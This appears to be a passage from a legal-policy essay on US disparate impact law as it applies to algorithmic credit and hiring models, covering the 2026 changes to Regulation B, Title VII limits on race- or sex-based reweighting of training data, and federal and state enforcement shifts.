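The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in every kind of credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act by writing Regulation B, which for decades recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact liability. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April, removed the test with effect from 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026).

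The CFPB argues that the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the new wording makes lenders' obligations clearer. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the Act lacks the language that usually supports disparate impact claims, and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the agency.

Two fair housing groups and two consultancies challenged the rule in a federal court in Washington on 27 May. The consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, and BLDS was part of the team that monitored Upstart. The plaintiffs argue that the Act allows disparate impact claims and that the CFPB has no power to remove them. They also accuse the agency of abandoning a longstanding interpretation without good reason. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that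 they also consider the rule invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director was appointed. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, the plaintiffs say in their complaint that the CFPB acknowledges the changes are likely to increase credit discrimination.

Past decisions favour the critics, since courts have consistently found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, as Black and colleagues point out. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act but, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), had made no similar ruling about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The current case may well reach the Supreme Court. The plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule is in force while the case continues. The court's timetable for written arguments runs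 until 12 January 2027.

The rule also restricts for-profit lenders' use of special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one during the monitorship, with lower interest rates for applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The monitor and the advocacy groups declined to take part, without judging its merits.

### What still applies

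The CFPB can change its regulation but not the Act, so an applicant can still ask a court to read the Act differently than the CFPB does. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did in July 2025, when the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had never checked its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). It also alleged that one input, the average default rate at the applicant's college, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms, and that a separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. No court has tested these allegations. Earnest agreed to drop the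 input and the rule, adopt written policies for its use of AI and report regularly to the state.

The attorney general brought the case under the state's consumer protection law, according to Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025). A state that relies on a law like this doesn't have to wait for the federal dispute to end, so a lender that operates nationally may need to search for alternatives whatever the CFPB requires.

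But lawsuits may be a weaker incentive than federal supervision. The people Black and colleagues interviewed before the rule said lenders tested their models mainly because federal examiners visited regularly and asked to see the results. If examiners stop asking about disparate impact, more of the work will fall to applicants who sue. They have to identify the less discriminatory model themselves, and they will struggle to build one unless the lender has to hand over its data.

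## Hiring tests: whether weights based on race or sex are lawful

Many lenders keep race out of training because they fear a disparate treatment claim, and employers have even more reason to be careful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, bans both disparate treatment and unjustified disparate impact. Since 1991 it has also banned adjusting test scores by race or sex. An employer that finds a disparity in its screening software therefore has a legal reason to reduce it, but some ways of doing so are illegal.

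### One screening model and five ways to change it

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and has time for 340 interviews. A model trained on the company's past hiring decisions scores each résumé from 0 to 100. Sex is not an input, but one input is whether the applicant has ever been out of work for more than six months, which is more common among the women. The 340 highest scorers are 200 men and 140 women, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.70.

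| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Adverse impact ratio | Does the applicant's own sex affect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | No |
| Separate cut-offs for men and women | 170 | 170 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Training weights by sex and outcome, with sex as an input | 178 | 162 | 0.91 | Yes |
| The same weights, without sex as an input | 187 | 153 | 0.82 | No |
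| Career gaps removed from the inputs | 185 | 155 | 0.84 | No |
| The fairest of 50 versions with similar accuracy | 188 | 152 | 0.81 | No |

Because the number of interviews is fixed, each of these changes takes some interviews away from men.

### Separate cut-offs

The 1991 ban, section 703(l) of Title VII, forbids employers to adjust scores on "employment related tests", use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). Congress was reacting to a practice at public employment offices, which gave job seekers an aptitude test and reported each score as a percentile among people of the same race. Two people with the same number of right answers could therefore get different scores. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* discusses how the Labor and Justice departments came to opposite conclusions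 about whether this scoring was legal.

Separate cut-offs are therefore the easiest case to decide. They are banned even when the employer is trying to reduce a disparity. A company might argue that a résumé score isn't an "employment related test", but requiring a higher score from men would still be disparate treatment.

Physical tests are a partial exception. Some police forces set different standards for men and women so that similar shares of each pass. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the FBI could require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees if the two standards were equally demanding. The court relied on physical differences between the sexes, so its reasoning would be hard to extend to résumé screening.

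### Weights in training

For the ten job applicants in the earlier example, Kamiran-Calders weights amounted to a cut-off of 31 percent for women and 73 percent for men when the model used sex as an input. A court would probably see little difference between such a model and one with separate cut-offs for each sex, since a man and a woman with identical résumés would get different scores.

If the classifier doesn't use sex as an input, identical résumés get identical scores, but the weights still favour résumés more common among women. Suppose the company gives each woman it hired a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1. If women made up 90 percent of past hires with a certain kind of résumé, those hires have an average weight of 1.9, and a score of 40 becomes 56. If women made up only 10 percent, a score of 40 becomes 42.

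Whether these weights "alter the results" of a test is unsettled, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it. A rejected man could argue that the company knew what the unweighted model would have done and changed the outcome because of sex. The company could answer that applicants had no results until the finished model scored them, and that choosing weights is part of writing the test, like deciding how many questions to ask on each subject. Even if section 703(l) doesn't apply, the next subsection makes an employment practice unlawful if sex was a motivating factor in it. The man could argue that sex motivated the choice of weights.

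### Ricci v. DeStefano and the timing of a change

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used a written exam to decide promotions, and white firefighters did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and unequal pass rates alone are not enough. In 2011 a federal appeals court extended this reasoning to sex.

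The majority in *Ricci* also wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The same change to the screening model could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on when the company makes it. If the company scores the 1,000 applicants, sees the ratio of 0.70 and then removes career gaps from the model, at least 15 men lose interviews they were about to get. They can compare themselves with the firefighters, although they didn't spend months studying for a published exam. Nobody has a result to lose if the company instead makes the change after testing the model on last year's applications, before anyone new applies.

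Companies often retrain hiring software, so each update comes after one group of applicants and before another. It is safer to change the model only between hiring rounds.

The company may also have better evidence than New Haven had that it would lose a disparate impact case. Its model learned to imitate past hiring decisions, and there is no evidence that people with high scores do the job better. If the company couldn't prove that the scores were job-related, it would have good reason to expect to lose under the traditional test.

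### What the university admissions ruling may add

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against admissions systems that considered applicants' race. The decision applied the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, which binds governments, and Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, but did not interpret Title VII. The ruling therefore does not directly govern a private employer's weights. A city that weighted its training data by race would have to satisfy both the Constitution and Title VII.

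Courts could still extend the reasoning to hiring. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, linked the wording of Title VI to that of Title VII. The Court also criticised racial categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" as arbitrary and objected to preferences with no end point. Weights based on race need such categories. They have an end point of sorts, because the Kamiran-Calders formula gives everyone a weight of 1 once the groups' recorded hiring rates are equal, but nobody can say when that will happen.

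### Three ways to draw the line

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) predicted that courts would probably treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", because earlier admissions cases had increasingly rejected numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. An article from the Partnership on AI similarly compares using a protected attribute inside a model to a point system. This comparison works well for the weighted model that has sex as an input, but it is weaker for the other weighted model, which gives no applicant points for being a woman.

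Stanford HAI reports that courts have long permitted explicit racial and gender preferences in government contracting. Ho and Xiang think a fairness adjustment might be defensible on similar grounds if its size matches the organisation's own responsibility for past discrimination. Suppose the company reviews its old files and finds that managers rejected 30 women who met the standard applied to men. A correction for those 30 decisions would fit this approach. Kamiran-Calders weights would not, because they remove the whole gap in hiring, whatever its cause.

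Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, objects to starting from affirmative action, because doing so assumes that the employer has discriminated and needs an excuse. She argues that taking race into account to remove bias from a model is not automatically discrimination against white people. On this view, separate cut-offs are still unlawful, but the company may use data on sex to discover that career gaps cause much of the disparity, then remove career gaps as an input for everyone. It may also choose among the 50 versions. The weighted model without sex as an input could also be lawful because it applies one rule to all applicants, but this is less certain.

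The main objection to Kim's view concerns the company's motive. Since a 1979 case about veterans' preferences, the Supreme Court has distinguished between adopting a neutral rule because it harms a group and adopting it despite that harm. The company knows that, with only 340 interviews, more places for women mean fewer for men. But it can reasonably say that it wanted to remove an irrelevant barrier, and Kim denies that men were entitled to the old model's results.

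A third group of arguments depends on when and why a model uses race or sex. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that using race to decide which other facts are informative need not be disparate treatment. If a career gap predicted poor performance among men but not among women, for example, telling the model each applicant's sex would make its scores more accurate for both. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (Bent, 2020) considers a promotion algorithm that uses race to offset a disparity it would otherwise produce. Bent says the answers are unclear but concludes that the law leaves some room for race-aware design.

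Hellman's argument is stronger under the Constitution than under section 703(l), which has no exception for accuracy. A man and a woman with the same career gap would still get different scores. Kim's distinction is easier to reconcile with that section and with the Court's discussion of test design in *Ricci*.

### Whether a neutral change can be discrimination

The Justice Department now rejects much of Kim's position. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion dated 9 June 2026, argues that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On this view, if career gaps were more common among Black applicants, a company that stopped using gaps as an input so that it would interview more Black applicants would be discriminating against everyone else.

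Little legal authority supports this claim. The lawyers cite a passage in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case, about decisions by government actors, and Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a public high school's admissions policy.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. The lawyers accept that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative supports an inference of intentional discrimination. To avoid that inference, an employer has to compare how its options affect different groups and may have to switch to another option because of those effects. It makes little sense to treat that switch as discrimination too.

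The opinion would make disparate impact cases much harder to win. An employer would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. The worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative practice was just as good, including on cost. The employer would win if the alternative's effectiveness was reasonably debatable. Many of the 50 versions of the screening model would not meet that standard, since their accuracy differs slightly from one sample of data to the next.

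Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, disputes the claim that disparate impact law forces employers to favour some groups. She chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025. She points out that the law protects people of every race and sex and forbids only unjustified disparities. Her example is a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it couldn't link to the job, although many of them had already done such work successfully. For the screening model, she would ask whether a career gap helps predict how well someone will work.

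### The federal retreat

The Justice Department's opinion followed an executive order of April 2025, in which President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and give its enforcement low priority. The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped pursuing disparate impact claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

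In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, also announced that it would no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context, in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. The commissioners argue that almost every policy affects groups differently, and that balancing results by race is the only reliable protection against a disparate impact lawsuit. The statement has little direct effect on employers, because the FTC doesn't enforce Title VII. It matters more to sellers of screening software, whom the FTC might otherwise have accused of unfair discrimination under consumer law. The statement isn't binding and leaves state laws in place.

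### The four-fifths benchmark

The four-fifths benchmark comes from guidelines that the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The EEOC now plans to withdraw its version. In its agenda, it projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360 reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC can't withdraw the Labor Department's copy, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) in the Code of Federal Regulations, but that copy relies partly on a 1965 executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

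Withdrawal would not remove a legal limit. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that under Title VII it can issue binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting, so the benchmark was never binding. Title VII itself contains no numerical benchmark.

The FTC calls the four-fifths rule a suspect method, and the ratio it uses doesn't account for sample size. Suppose a company has 20 male and 20 female applicants and interviews eight men and six women. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 0.875, which passes. A company with 20,000 applicants of each sex that interviews 40 percent of the men and 38 percent of the women has a ratio of 0.95, yet chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The rule is only a rough screen, so a court could still find a disparity if a developer tunes a model to reach exactly 0.80.

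The EEOC also wants to stop requiring employers to report workforce data, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice disparities.

### What employers still have to obey

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so neither the president nor an agency can repeal it, as Berry (2026) notes in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't end private lawsuits or claims under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Judges may find the opinion persuasive but don't have to follow it.

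In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, published the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They describe disparate impact liability as longstanding and constitutional, and say they will defend and enforce it. They also recommend collecting data to check whether practices are fair. The guidance creates no new duties, and its signatories are in open conflict with the administration, but they can enforce their own states' laws.

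A national employer therefore faces legal risk whether or not it measures disparities. If it stops measuring them, it may miss an alternative that a worker or a state later uses against it. Its records could also support a claim by a rejected applicant from the other group if it keeps measuring disparities and changes its model in response. In *Ames v. Ohio* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a higher standard of proof for plaintiffs from majority groups. Former agency leaders have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

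### Colorado and the claim about truthful outputs

Federal officials also argue that rules against bias make AI systems less truthful. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain how federal consumer law overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". His main example was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring.

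Colorado had changed its law by the time the FTC responded. The company xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, and the state replaced it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law focuses more on the real-world results of AI systems and less on the technology, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of the lawsuit, while the state's attorney general prepared a hearing on detailed rules.

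In its July *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that a company may deceive consumers by steering a model's outputs away from what they expect, even to comply with a law like Colorado's. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC thinks that fear of disparate impact liability may push companies to suppress accuracy, and that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it in this way.

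Critics reject the premise. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Tech Policy Press) points out that Colorado's original law did not expressly require anyone to build ideological bias into a model. The ACLU (2026) argues that state rules on algorithms cover fields where the law has long banned similar discrimination by people. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

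The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's has another weakness. The FTC concedes that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about what its model is designed to do. A vendor could then obey both laws by reducing a disparity as state law requires and telling its customers that it does so.

### What would make a hiring score false

Whether the weights make a score false depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Take the woman whose score rises from 40 to 56 when the company weights its training data. If the score is supposed to be the chance that the company's past managers would have hired someone with her résumé, 40 is right and 56 is wrong. The federal position is strongest here, because a vendor that promised an accurate forecast of those decisions and secretly changed the scores would be misleading its customers.

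Employers, however, usually want to know whether the applicant would do the job well. If managers had turned down capable women, 56 percent of people with her résumé might do well, and the weighted score would be right. If managers had judged everyone fairly, the figure might be 40 percent, and the unweighted score would be accurate and the weighted score too high. The hiring records would look the same in both cases, so the employer couldn't tell from them which score was right. The same problem arose with undiagnosed depression.

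Critics of the federal position can therefore fairly say that there is no special reason to treat the scores of a model trained on past decisions as accurate. Kim similarly argues that algorithms reflect their makers' choices and don't uncover an objective truth about merit. But this doesn't show that the weights make the scores more accurate. Using the weights means assuming that fair decisions would have produced equal hiring rates, and for some jobs applicants' qualifications differ between groups.

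As with refused borrowers, the company has no performance records for the people it rejected, and the ratings of those it hired may come from the same managers. Interviewing a random sample of low-scoring applicants would help too. Until then, the original score is best described as a prediction of whom the company used to hire.

An interview list, by contrast, is a decision about whom to see first, so it can't be true or false. A company that interviews the fairest model's top 340 applicants makes no false statement about anyone, unless it also presents the scores as probabilities of success. Telling customers about the weights would address much of the FTC's concern, but a rejected man could use that disclosure as evidence that sex influenced the model.
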